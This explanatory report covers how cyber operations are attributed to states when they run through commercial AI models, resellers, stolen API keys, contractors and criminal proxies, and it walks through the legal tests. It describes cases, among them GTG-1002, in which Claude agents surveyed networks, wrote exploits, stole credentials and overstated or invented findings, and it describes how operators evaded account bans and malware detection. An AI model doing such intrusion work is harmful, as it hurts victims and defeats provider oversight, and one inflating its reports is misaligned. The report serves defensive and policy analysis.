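# Attribution and accountability when states act through commercial AI and criminal infrastructure

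## What it means to attribute an operation to a state

Attribution means working out who is responsible for a hostile act. In this report, the act is a cyber operation, in which someone breaks into another party's computers to spy, sabotage, or collect material for an influence campaign. Governments sponsor many of these operations and rarely admit to them. They also run them through AI models, cloud services and criminal tools that other people operate and thousands of other customers use, so there can be many intermediaries between the government that wanted an operation and the machine that carried it out.

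In an invented case, the intelligence service of a country called Arland wants the network plans of an electricity company in another country, Belmark. It hires a contractor, a small security firm in Arland's capital. The contractor wants an AI model to draft deceptive emails, write code and sort whatever it steals. It buys access from a reseller instead of opening an account in its own name. The reseller holds accounts with an AI company in a third country and asks no questions. The contractor sends the stolen plans to a server it rents from a criminal hosting business in a fourth country. Some weeks later, an engineer at the electricity company notices an odd connection leaving the network at night.

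The AI company is a provider, a company that runs an AI model or cloud service for customers. The reseller sells an API key, a secret string that lets software use the provider's model and identifies the account to bill, here the reseller's. The contractor could instead have picked an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they use it. The contractor hides where its traffic comes from by sending it to the victim through a relay network of rented or hijacked devices. The criminal business is a bulletproof host, a hosting company that knowingly ignores abuse complaints. The contractor is a proxy, a non-state person, group or company that carries out operations serving a state.

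"Who did it?" combines three questions: which machines and people carried out the intrusion; which state, if any, Belmark will blame in public; and whose conduct it was in law. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), by Chen, Coco and colleagues, a group of Chinese and European lawyers, calls the answers technical, political and legal attribution. The distinction is not controversial. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, also makes it in *Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents* (2023), as does Canada in its official position, which CCDCOE, a cyber defence research centre in Tallinn, reproduces.

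### Which machines, and which people

Technical attribution means using forensic evidence to identify the machines, tools and people behind an operation. Government agencies and private security firms do most of it. According to Chatham House, the London policy institute, a few civil society groups such as Bellingcat do it too.

Investigators often start from an IP address. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* describes another invented case, an attack on a US military computer in San Francisco, with traffic coming from a machine in Arkansas. Public registries show which internet company holds the machine's address, and a subpoena to that company identifies the subscriber, an 84-year-old woman named Karen. A search of her computer finds malicious software that keeps contacting an address in Greece. Any of these steps can fail. The internet company may keep its logs only briefly,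 or share one address among many subscribers. If Karen lived abroad, the investigators would need a foreign government's help or would have to break into her computer themselves.

Even if a man called George is at the keyboard in Greece, the computer's address alone does not prove it, since somebody else may have stolen his login. Lin compares this to a fatal road accident, where the police may know whose car it was but not who was driving.

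Belmark's investigators face the same problem with the contractor's relay network, so they will look for other clues. According to *'Unpacking' technical attribution and challenges for ensuring stability in cyberspace*, an essay on Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, the main ones are the intruder's tools, its servers and domain names, and its habits once inside a network. Two break-ins suggest one culprit if they involve the same custom program, use the same server at the same time, or show an operator gathering the same information in the same order from every new machine. Investigators share such findings as indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as an address or a file fingerprint, that others can use to check for the same intruder. If a gas company elsewhere finds a match, the two incidents are probably connected.

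This usually produces a labelled cluster of activity, but the label doesn't identify the people responsible. The clues have also become weaker. Many intruders have replaced their own tools with free software that anyone can use, and groups that work for the same sponsor share resources. Some intruders plant false flags, which are traces that point to somebody else. Several intruders may be inside a prominent victim's network at once, leaving traces that are hard to separate. Private firms also usually have no power to trace the payments for the servers.

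Sources differ on where technical attribution ends. Securelist limits it to identifying the cluster and treats finding the people behind it as part of political attribution. A speaker at a cyber law seminar, whose remarks appear in a military law review on a Dutch government site, also includes identifying the likely perpetrator and stating the degree of certainty. The second usage is more convenient because identifying a person is a factual question, even when only a government has the means to answer it.

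Suppose Belmark's investigators are lucky. One of the contractor's employees registered a domain name with a personal email address, which leads them to two names and a photograph of the office. They have answered the technical question about as well as anyone ever does, but they still do not know who ordered the job. The contractor has other clients, and a rival electricity company or a criminal gang might also pay for those plans.

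Belmark's spies might instead intercept a message in which an Arland intelligence officer orders the theft and names the contractor. Belmark would then know a great deal about Arland's role, but perhaps nothing about which of the contractor's employees typed the commands.

### Which state to blame in public

Political attribution is a government's public statement that another state was behind an operation. Estonia's official position, also in the CCDCOE collection, describes attribution as a national political decision that rests on technical and legal considerations. Because it is a decision, Belmark may be sure of its facts and still say nothing, either to protect its trade talks with Arland or to avoid revealing that it reads the intelligence service's messages.

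A state that publicly attributes an operation may choose to give no evidence. Canada holds that states have no obligation to publish the basis for an attribution. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), agreed by experts from 25 states not including Canada, says that a state which accuses another of wrongful acts should substantiate the charge. The two positions can be reconciled, since a government can substantiate a charge in private.

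A public accusation does not have to be a legal one. According to Chatham House, governments rarely mention international law when they name a culprit, and none has yet explicitly linked such a statement to a breach of international law. Some fear retaliation, some want to keep the rules vague because they run operations of their own, and some lack the evidence.

A statement of this kind can prepare the ground for Belmark to protest or expel Arland's diplomats, both of which are lawful even without a finding that Arland acted illegally. A countermeasure, by contrast, is an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state may take against the responsible state to make it comply with its obligations. As Chen and colleagues point out, political attribution cannot by itself justify a countermeasure, which requires a prior wrongful act attributable to the state it targets. Belmark's statement naming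 Arland would therefore not be enough to justify disabling a server on Arland's territory.

### Whose conduct it is in law

Legal attribution means treating conduct as a state's own under the law of state responsibility. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually known as the Articles on State Responsibility. The text is not a treaty, but courts and governments largely accept it as a statement of customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

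The basic formula is in Article 2. An internationally wrongful act is conduct, whether an action or an omission, that

- is attributable to a state under international law, and
- breaches an international obligation of that state.

Both elements are necessary. The International Law Commission (2007) explains in its commentary that neither damage nor an intention to harm is generally required, although a particular obligation may require either. Arland's own law permits the operation, but that is no defence. The Dutch government's *International law in cyberspace*, a paper for parliament, adds the standard qualification that a recognised ground may excuse what would otherwise be wrongful. The Articles list six such grounds, including consent and self-defence.

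On the first element, Arland's intelligence service is an organ of the state, so what it does in its official capacity is Arland's conduct, even if its officers exceed their orders. This rule covers the hiring of the contractor, since the Commission treats a contract made by a state organ as an act of the state. It does not automatically cover the break-in, which the contractor carried out.

Under international law, a state does not answer for everything its citizens and companies do. The Commission explains that responsibility should attach to the state as an organisation, and that people acting on their own account should be treated separately from it. Having an office in Arland's capital does not by itself make the contractor's conduct attributable to Arland. Belmark has to identify the actors and their association with the state with "reasonable certainty", a phrase the Commission takes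 from the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal. For a hired firm, the link will usually be the state's instructions, direction or control, but international courts have not agreed on how much control is required.

Lin's example shows how much this limits which states an attack can be attributed to. George is a Chinese citizen who typed in Greece and belongs to a Russian crime group. Two weeks before the attack, the head of that group had dinner with a friend in the Russian security service, who complained about some activity at the San Francisco facility. Neither of them mentioned computers. Lin thinks one could plausibly blame Greece, China, the crime group or Russia, and that choosing among them is a matter of policy and politics. That may well describe what governments do, but legally some of the candidates look much weaker than others. George's citizenship does not make the attack China's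 conduct. As for Greece, the experts in the 2021 United Nations report agreed that an operation's origin in a state's territory or infrastructure may be insufficient by itself to attribute it to that state. That leaves the crime group, which is not a state, and Russia, where the case depends on what one can infer from the dinner.

The use of an AI model makes attribution a little harder still. Chen and colleagues observe that automated systems may work with little or no direct human intervention, and that this obscures the human agency on which state responsibility has traditionally depended. The problem is mild in the Belmark case, because a person at the contractor's office gave the model its tasks.

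Even if Belmark can prove that the intelligence service directed every step, it must still establish the second element of a wrongful act, that Arland breached an obligation. The usual candidates are the duty to respect another state's sovereignty, the ban on intervening in its affairs, and human rights law. Governments disagree about how some of these, particularly sovereignty, apply to computers. Copying a set of plans would also raise quite different arguments from using them to black out a city, even if the contractor, AI model and chain of command were the same.

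### Who else can answer for it

International law binds mainly states, and Chatham House notes that some writers therefore say proxies operate in a "normative safe zone". The exceptions apply mostly in wartime, when some rules of armed conflict bind civilian hackers as well as soldiers.

Individuals and companies answer mostly under criminal and domestic law, which does not require deciding whether the operation was Arland's. A prosecutor in Belmark can charge the two employees with breaking into a computer system without naming Arland in the indictment, though arresting them may be difficult. Individuals are also liable for war crimes and other international crimes whether or not their conduct is attributable to a state. The liability of the reseller, the provider and the host depends on the laws of the countries where each does business. The host knew what sort of customers it had, while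 the provider may have known nothing, and that difference will matter a good deal to any court.

### The UN norms

The UN norms are eleven voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace that exist alongside the binding rules. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026) traces them to a group of government experts that finished its work in 2015. The General Assembly then, without a vote, called on all states to be guided by the group's report, and the experts of 2021 added guidance on how to apply each norm. The norms cover matters such as cooperation after an incident and the protection of critical infrastructure. They express what states expect of one another but do not forbid anything that international law otherwise allows, so a state that merely disregards a norm has not committed an internationally wrongful act.

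The same conduct can fall under both, and the European Union's *EU Statement* (2026), delivered at the UN in July, gives ransomware as an example. International law prohibits a state from using ransomware to interfere coercively in another state's affairs. Under the norms, states should not use it to disrupt critical infrastructure. If Arland's contractor locked up the electricity company's computers, Belmark could invoke the norm without showing that Arland was trying to coerce it. That would give Belmark grounds for a diplomatic complaint, but it would have to rely on the binding rule to claim reparation or take a countermeasure.

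No state is on record as explicitly opposing the eleven norms, according to Kastelic, but Cuba and Iran have questioned their legitimacy, and Russia and Nicaragua are among those that have doubted whether voluntary norms are effective. These governments want new norms or a binding instrument, while most of those that spoke in the 2023 debates preferred to put the existing norms into practice. There is also a dispute about whether the norm on what a state knowingly allows on its territory restates a duty that is already binding. The argument has moved to the Global Mechanism, a permanent UN forum that held its first substantive session in July 2026.

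## How state operators use commercial and open AI models

The contractor in the Belmark case accessed its AI model through a reseller. It could also have opened an account with the provider under a false name, used an API key stolen from another customer, or run an open-weight model on its own machines. The method of access determines who has the records an investigator needs to learn what the contractor asked the model to do.

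### Four routes to a model

| Route | Who holds records of the use | Who may wrongly appear responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Account in a false name | The provider | The person whose identity the operator borrowed, if that person exists |
| Reseller | The provider has the requests, but only the reseller can tell which customer sent them | The reseller or its other customers |
| Stolen API key | The provider, under the name of the key's owner | The key's owner |
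| Open-weight model on the operator's own machines | Only the operator | Nobody by default, though suspicion may fall on the country where the model was made |

An operator who uses one account under a false name still leaves a full record of its requests with one company. Some operators avoid this by spreading their use over many accounts. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a series on how hackers use AI, describes two groups that Google links to China. One tried to use a script that automatically registers paid accounts and immediately cancels them, so that losing any one account to a ban would matter little. The other pooled accounts at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI behind a single relay. Each company would then hold only part of the record, and would probably struggle to reconstruct the operation from it.

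Resellers also complicate attribution because buyers cannot be sure which model they are getting. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap access to the company's Claude models but passed requests to a different model and stole the customers' logins. Anyone investigating one of those customers might ask Anthropic for records that another company holds. Conversely, Google reported in February 2026 on underground services that claimed to run independent models but relied on commercial ones, so a commercial provider may have records of a customer who thought there were none.

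A stolen key is the worst route for innocent parties. Anthropic says the thief gains something to sell, computing power that someone else pays for, and cover, because the activity appears under the owner's name. In one extortion campaign, the intruders used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing its traffic with that of the keys' owners. SecurityBrief, a trade news site, reports a variant from Google's investigations, in which an intruder broke into a company's cloud account and switched on AI services there, making the victim the customer. These examples mostly involve criminals and activists, but a state could do the same. If Arland's contractor had used a key stolen from a hospital, the spying on the electricity company would have appeared in the provider's logs under the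 hospital's name.

An open-weight model running on the operator's own machines leaves no record with a provider. The machines may keep logs, but an investigator will see them only by seizing the machines or breaking into them, or if the operator makes a mistake. Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model, so finding one is weak evidence that the operator is Chinese.

Targets occasionally receive traces of an operator's AI use. ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, reports that a suspected Chinese spy posing as a reporter sent a target a link ending in "source=chatgpt.com". The target concluded that the sender was using ChatGPT for research.

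### Three operations that used Claude

Most public evidence on how states use commercial models comes from the providers, and Anthropic's accounts are among the most detailed. Anthropic labels each group it catches with a number and the prefix GTG, for "Generative Threat Group".

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected GTG-1002, a group it judged to be Chinese state-sponsored. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

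The group built its own software around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An agent is a model that can run tools and act on the results. The software split each intrusion into small tasks, handed them to several copies of Claude, and tracked progress over several days. Claude surveyed networks, found weaknesses, wrote and tested code to exploit them, collected login details, and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests. At their peak, requests came several times a second.

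The human operators kept four decisions for themselves:

- which organisations to target
- whether to go from surveying a network to breaking into it
- whether to use stolen login details to get further inside
- which data to take and keep

These decisions took little time. In one example, Claude worked on a break-in for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

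The 80 to 90% figure measures how much of the work AI did, not how much control it had. Someone who picks the target and approves the attack is still directing it, even if AI does nearly all the work in between.

Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported login details that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic regarded at the time as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. It found signs that the group later passed its access to other teams, which may have used different tools.

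GTG-20006, the Russian operation that Anthropic reported in September 2026, handed even more of its routine work to Claude. Anthropic considers the operation consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, as Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and drone companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

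That number includes organisations that appear only in the group's planning, so it is not a count of break-ins. But Anthropic reports that the group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority and email from at least eight organisations. It also stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days using Claude to help work out how the system was built.

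The group automated most of the steps in between. Its agents

- researched and registered web domains, and set up servers
- sent deceptive emails and watched for victims who fell for them
- extracted and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data
- checked whether security products had begun to detect the group's malicious software, and rebuilt it if they had

People still set the targets and reviewed what came back. Otherwise they stepped in mainly to revise the instructions that drove the automated work.

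The automatic rebuilding hinders investigators as well as harming victims. It changes a file's fingerprint, so indicators of compromise based on the old version no longer match. Publishing these indicators used to force a group to spend time and money on new tools. Anthropic thinks that, at least in theory, a capable group can now replace its tools faster than defenders learn to recognise them.

GTG-10007, from the same report, is harder to classify. Its operators spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were undergraduates studying computing at a university in the province, and one of them was interviewing for a job in offensive operations at a Chinese security company. The group targeted about fifty organisations, including schools, retailers, energy companies and government agencies in several countries.

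It ran several projects at once, and some continued while the operators were away. One surveyed government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia. Another looked for unknown flaws in network equipment and found more than a dozen candidates in one month. Thirteen agents collected public material on a schedule, including from US military and government websites, and a separate process summarised it in the style of an intelligence report.

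Anthropic calls the activity espionage and thinks the collection matched state intelligence priorities, but it does not name an agency that ordered the work. It also found that the operators' hands-on intrusions targeted only victims in China, which is odd for a group so interested in foreign governments. Yet it reports that the group retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Perhaps the automated workflows did this with little human involvement, but Anthropic does not explain it. The facts could fit a state project, junior staff at a contractor, or ambitious students building a portfolio.

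### Operations outside the providers' view

Dream, an Israeli security firm, discovered the July 2026 intrusion into Taiwanese government systems through an online archive of nearly 1,400 files, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first 'near-autonomous' AI attack on government target in Taiwan*. No provider reported the intrusion. Over four days, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They then probed a nuclear safety agency, government IT suppliers and at least seven energy companies.

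Dream identified two open-source agent frameworks, Hermes and OpenClaw, although CyberScoop writes that the hackers used open-source models. An agent framework is software that lets a model plan and act. Dream could not determine which model the operators used with the frameworks, as Lee (2026) explains in *Dark models*, an opinion article by an analyst at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. So it is quite possible that a provider has a full record of the intrusion and doesn't know it, but it is also possible that no such record exists.

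Accounts differ on how autonomous the attack was. The chairman of the Taiwan Network Information Center described it as fully automated, according to Liu's CNN report, *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*. Dream called it "near-autonomous" and stressed that such a system needs much careful adjustment. A security executive quoted by SC Media pointed out that people had chosen the targets, defined the objectives and assembled the framework. Taiwan's digital ministry said the hackers had combined conventional operations with AI agents. On this evidence, the division of labour between people and AI looks much like that in GTG-1002, perhaps with fewer interruptions.

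The evidence about who carried out the attack is thin. Paganini (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*, relays the Financial Times's finding that the operators' internal messages were in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China. The stolen data were in Traditional Chinese, which Taiwan uses. Experts told CNN that a link to China was highly probable, but one cannot tell from the script whether the instigator was a government or a private group. The ministry confirmed only that the attack came from overseas, and neither it nor Dream named a culprit.

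Later in August, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 said Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop malicious software, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a syndicated Bloomberg story. TeamT5 had obtained scripts and logs showing DeepSeek, a Chinese company's open-weight model, in use throughout the operations. A group called Grimfengxi used it to write code that exploits software flaws. Another, Teleboyi, used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third, Huapi, used a Chinese model to attack a Taiwanese company's email system. That model was probably DeepSeek, but the researchers could not always identify the model.

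The doubling comes from one firm's comparison over time, and the groups may have become busier for other reasons. The logs are better evidence that the groups used the model than that the model caused the increase.

TeamT5 says DeepSeek is popular because it is fairly powerful, cheap to run, easy to customise and only lightly restricted. American models also remain attractive. TeamT5 found that a group called Slime22 had used Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems. Another security firm, CyCraft, found that a small company selling hacking tools had used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled companies from its services, so a Chinese contractor that wants to use Claude has a strong reason to hide its identity.

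### How widespread the practice is

Google sees misuse of its own Gemini models and also investigates break-ins for clients through its subsidiary Mandiant, so it is well placed to judge how hackers use AI. In February 2026 it thought they were only beginning to show interest in agents, but by May it was describing use on an industrial scale. It reported that APT45, a North Korean group, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check code that exploited them. The Chinese group APT27 had used Gemini to speed up work on a program that was probably for managing a relay network.

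Google found in May that hackers, like other customers, mostly used models for research and troubleshooting. It also saw people from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia using AI to produce political material for influence operations, but none of these attempts had given them a breakthrough capability.

SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* summarises further cases from Google's September report. An Iran-backed group used AI to find email addresses and translate deceptive messages, and a North Korean group used it to support cryptocurrency theft. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said that one can now assume all hacking groups use AI in some capacity, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. The security company TrendAI tracks state-aligned groups, and its *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) found that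 they used AI in more stages of their intrusions during the first half of the year.

By November, Google was reporting a move from basic prompting to autonomous frameworks with several agents. *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'* (Mancini, 2026), a story for The Hill, reports Google's announcement that the threat had reached "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several phases of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Google's accompanying statement described hackers' systems that study software updates and build attacks "without human involvement". Both descriptions can be true if the people do their part before those systems start work. Hultquist added that the attacks exploit unfixed flaws faster and on a larger scale, but don't rely on groundbreaking methods.

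The number of state operations that use AI is much harder to estimate. Martin notes that Anthropic's September report gives no broad figures on how much misuse it detects, and a provider's selected cases are not enough to estimate them.

### What changes for investigators

Anthropic thinks an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. A long, skilful campaign against many victims used to suggest that a state was responsible, because few others could pay for the specialists. But over the eight months covered by Anthropic's September report, a hacktivist, several criminals and a Russian espionage group all used AI to sustain campaigns of this kind.

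*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) lists the techniques used by 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and scores each account's risk from 0 to 100. The median account used 16 techniques, a range that Guru, Moix and Klein think might have indicated a well-resourced operation five years earlier. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques and got the maximum risk score, but several low-scoring accounts used more. Technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the other components of the score.

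These figures show that a wide range of techniques has become ordinary. They do not directly test whether skill predicts state involvement, because they measure risk and Anthropic selected accounts it knew a good deal about. Crude tools are not a reliable sign of amateurs either. If Anthropic's attribution is right, GTG-1002 was state-sponsored, yet it relied overwhelmingly on freely available tools.

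AI also makes grouping incidents by shared tools less reliable. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) discusses SilkParasite, a group that the security company Bitdefender links to China with medium confidence. SilkParasite spied on Central Asian governments using seven families of remote-access software written in several programming languages. Two of the families had the same overall design but different code, and Bitdefender suspects that the group gave an AI model the same specification twice. An investigator who found one family in Kazakhstan and the other in Uzbekistan might easily have attributed them to two different groups.

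Uren still sees SilkParasite as professional because it works quietly and with discipline, whereas GTG-1002's approach was noisy and full of errors. Investigators can therefore still learn something from the quality of a group's work, but a professional group need not work for a state. The choices that people still make themselves, rather than leave to AI, may be more useful. GTG-20006's interest in Ukrainian officials and drone technology narrows the list of likely sponsors far more than the quality of its code does. Even this evidence is only suggestive, as the mixture of targets in Changsha shows.

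The other change is in who can see the operation. David Agranovich, who works on security at Google, said of Anthropic's September report that the public knows how Claude was misused only because Anthropic investigated. Lee argues that Chinese AI companies do not report the criminal use of their models, so operations that move to those models become harder to trace and stop. DeepSeek may have records of an operator who uses its online service, even if it never discloses them, but when an operator runs the model privately, there is no provider that could have records.

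Investigators then depend on the operators' carelessness. Dream's archive was online, and CyCraft found its evidence about ChatGPT on a public shared drive containing thousands of the hackers' own screenshots. A more careful operator with a private model would not have left such an archive or screenshots where investigators could find them.

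## How contractors, criminals and rented networks create deniability

Good evidence about an operation does not stop the government behind it from denying everything. If Belmark accuses Arland of stealing the electricity company's network plans, Arland can give three different answers:

- "It was not our machine." The connection came from somebody's home router, or from a server in a fourth country.
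- "They do not work for us." The people at the keyboard were a private firm, criminals or patriotic volunteers.
- "We did not order this." The firm does some work for the government, but it did this job for itself or for another client.

Belmark needs different evidence to rebut each answer. Network records may show who controlled the router, and payments or contracts may show that the firm works for Arland. To prove that Arland ordered the theft, Belmark would want something like the intelligence officer's message asking for it.

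Deniability also has drawbacks for Arland. Everyone it hires or rents from learns a little about the operation, and some of them will choose targets that Arland would have left alone.

| Arrangement | Denial it mainly supports | What the state gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Relay network shared with other users | "It was not our machine" | Secrecy, since the supplier knows its customers and one seizure can stop several operations |
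| Paid contractor | "They do not work for us" and sometimes "We did not order this" | Some control over targets, and secrecy if the contractor's files leak |
| Hacktivist front | "They do not work for us" | Some control over volunteers, who usually want publicity |
| Tolerated criminals | "We did not order this" | Most of its control over targets and timing |
| Criminals' malicious software on machines they have already infected | "It was not our machine" | Reach, since the state can choose only among the criminals' victims |

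### QTFY, a supplier in Nanjing

In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the internet domains behind two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. *FBI Seizes China-Linked Hacking Platforms QScan and QTRouter Used Against Critical Infrastructure* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the department's press release, which attributes both platforms to a group called QTFY. The group's members work for a private company, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology. Its paying clients included the People's Liberation Army and the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

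QScan searched the internet for vulnerable devices, such as home routers and security cameras, and infected thousands of them automatically. On one day in 2024 it processed more than two million scanning and break-in tasks. The infected devices then joined QTRouter, a relay network that also included rented servers and commercial relay services. The group had exploited devices in more than 130 countries, according to an FBI official quoted in The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve*. A customer in China could therefore reach a victim through a device in the victim's region, and the victim's logs would show only that device.

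The commercial services also provided cover. *Inside China-nexus cyber espionage infrastructure* (2026), by Black Lotus Labs at the US telecoms company Lumen, explains that the network used subscription services known in China as "airports", which people buy to get around the government's internet censorship. State hackers' traffic therefore mixed with traffic from people evading the same state's censorship. Uren's *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (2026) reports Lumen's explanation that buying subscriptions was easier than hijacking and managing more devices.

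FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the FBI, the National Security Agency and a US military cyber unit, includes a timeline of the group's activity. These are some of the entries:

| Date | Target | What the advisory reports |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | US Department of Energy | Scanning and a failed attempt to get in |
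| August 2019 | US Justice Department, Federal Reserve and NASA | Use of a known flaw in remote-access software |
| 2021 | Taiwanese energy systems | Installation of remote-access malware |
| May 2024 | Defence contractors, banks, universities and others | Theft of data from more than 300 organisations worldwide |
| September 2024 | Three Energy Department laboratories and two US health agencies, among others | Use of previously unknown flaws |
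| March 2026 | US Senate and a hospital system | Scanning and failed attempts to get in |
| June 2026 | A US election system | Scanning and a failed attempt to get in |

Several of the most prominent targets on the list kept the hackers out. A Lumen researcher told Cybersecurity Dive that the campaign was classic espionage and that the company had seen no destructive component or influence operation.

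The FBI traced the machines to people through ordinary business records. According to The Bureau, a Canadian news site that summarises the FBI's affidavit, the investigation began in August 2019 with two failed attempts to break into a NASA server. The hackers used an internet address they had leased through an account in the name of a man in Changsha. That account was linked to two Gmail addresses, and search warrants to Google uncovered five connected accounts. These held years of complaints from organisations under attack, including an Ohio medical centre that wrote, "Attacking healthcare in a pandemic is just wrong."

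Small payments provided more evidence. In February 2022 a QTFY account paid $85.70 through PayPal to register one of the domains, using a Chinese bank card and an IP address in Jiangsu, the province around Nanjing. The payments also gave prosecutors a legal basis for the seizure, because US law permits the forfeiture of property bought with an international transfer meant to promote certain crimes.

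The affidavit ties the company to the state through payments from the Ministry of State Security. CPO Magazine's *FBI and DOJ Seize PRC-Linked QTFY Hacking Platform* reports that the Justice Department took these as a sign that the company had acted "on behalf of" China. Some of the hackers had served in the army and used their contacts there to win contracts and subcontracts. The advisory adds that the company had business relationships with two of the ministry's units. It also concludes, from distinctive text that users' software sent, that Chinese government personnel in four parts of the country had used QTRouter. This use is probably better evidence than the payments, because a ministry might pay a security firm for lawful work but has fewer innocent reasons to send its traffic through hijacked cameras.

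The public evidence is much weaker on who ordered each attack. The company sold access to other operators, and its staff traded ways into victims' networks with freelancers. The FBI says the company also had customers outside the Chinese government, but does not identify them. The advisory introduces its timeline as activity by QTFY's "products and infrastructure", which leaves some doubt about whether the company's staff or a customer carried out a given attack. Lumen describes QTFY as a supplier that leaves the intrusions to others, but the FBI says it also breaks into networks itself. China could admit being a customer and still deny ordering the attempt on the Senate.

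The group has also spent the past two years researching AI and building it into its work, according to the advisory, which does not name the models.

Because the customers shared a supplier, they were all vulnerable at once. Both platforms had the seized domains written into their code and used them for essential tasks such as logging in, so one court-authorised operation disabled both, regardless of who was using them.

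### i-Soon, and hacking without an order

QTFY is one of many such businesses. In 2024 the US government disrupted a relay network of more than 200,000 consumer devices. The Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* attributes the network to state-sponsored hackers at Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company. i-Soon, the business outsiders know best, started in Shanghai in 2010 and at times employed more than a hundred people.

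In March 2025 US prosecutors unsealed charges against eight i-Soon staff and two officers of China's police ministry, the Ministry of Public Security. The Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* alleges that i-Soon worked with at least 43 bureaus of that ministry and the Ministry of State Security, and that the bureaus sometimes operated independently of one another. It also alleges that i-Soon charged them roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and extra for analysing the contents.

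The indictment describes several degrees of state involvement, sometimes against the same victim:

- In December 2016 a police officer in Chengdu directed i-Soon to attack a New York newspaper opposed to the Communist Party. Its staff flooded the newspaper's website with traffic and briefly shut it down.
- In May 2017 the same officer gave i-Soon the administrator's username and password for that website.
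- In 2018 the police used software they had bought from i-Soon to get into the email of an employee at another newspaper.
- In 2022 and 2023 i-Soon staff broke into about 200 email accounts at a large US religious organisation. They offered the ministries access to them, after which at least one ministry took an interest and gave directions.

If the allegations are true, the state can't easily claim that it did not order the flooding of the website. The religious organisation is a more difficult case because i-Soon may have hacked it on its own initiative and looked for a buyer afterwards, as the indictment says it sometimes did. The state then took over an operation that it may not have requested. Whether that makes the earlier break-in the state's conduct is a legal question, separate from whether the state benefited.

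When hackers steal data on their own initiative and then offer it to a government, the government can get information without ordering the theft. The hackers also choose some of the targets for their own reasons. The FBI's *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies* (2025) describes Yin Kecheng, a freelancer with ties to i-Soon, who told an associate in 2013 that he wanted to "mess with the American military". He hoped to earn enough from the stolen data to buy a car. The FBI says this market encourages indiscriminate hacking while giving Beijing "a layer of plausible deniability".

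The contractors are also poor at keeping secrets. Somebody leaked i-Soon's internal documents online in 2024, and the company has since cut staff and moved offices. *12 Chinese hackers and officials charged by U.S. prosecutors* (Tucker and Kang, 2025) quotes the analyst Mei Danowski, who wrote that Chinese agencies regard such a company as "disposable". This limits the damage to the state because agencies can switch to another firm, though investigators can still use the leaked documents.

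### Russia's criminals and volunteers

Some proxies have no contract with the state. Tim Maurer's book *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018) distinguishes three relationships between states and hackers. In delegation, the state hires hackers and directs them. In orchestration, it supports a group that shares its aims but gives fewer detailed instructions. In sanctioning, it knows what the hackers are doing and lets them carry on.

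A single group can have more than one of these relationships. Britain's National Crime Agency reported in 2024 that, before 2019, Russian intelligence services had tasked Evil Corp, a crime group known for bank fraud and ransomware, with attacks and espionage against NATO members. After the United States charged the group's leader, his father-in-law, a former senior officer of the FSB security service, used his influence to protect its members from the Russian authorities. Evil Corp needed no government order to commit its ordinary crimes, so an investigator would not find one.

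The drawback for Russia is that the criminals it tolerates choose their targets for profit. In 2021 a Russian-speaking ransomware gang caused the shutdown of a major American fuel pipeline, and President Biden pressed Moscow to act against such groups, a dispute the Russian government probably did not want at the time.

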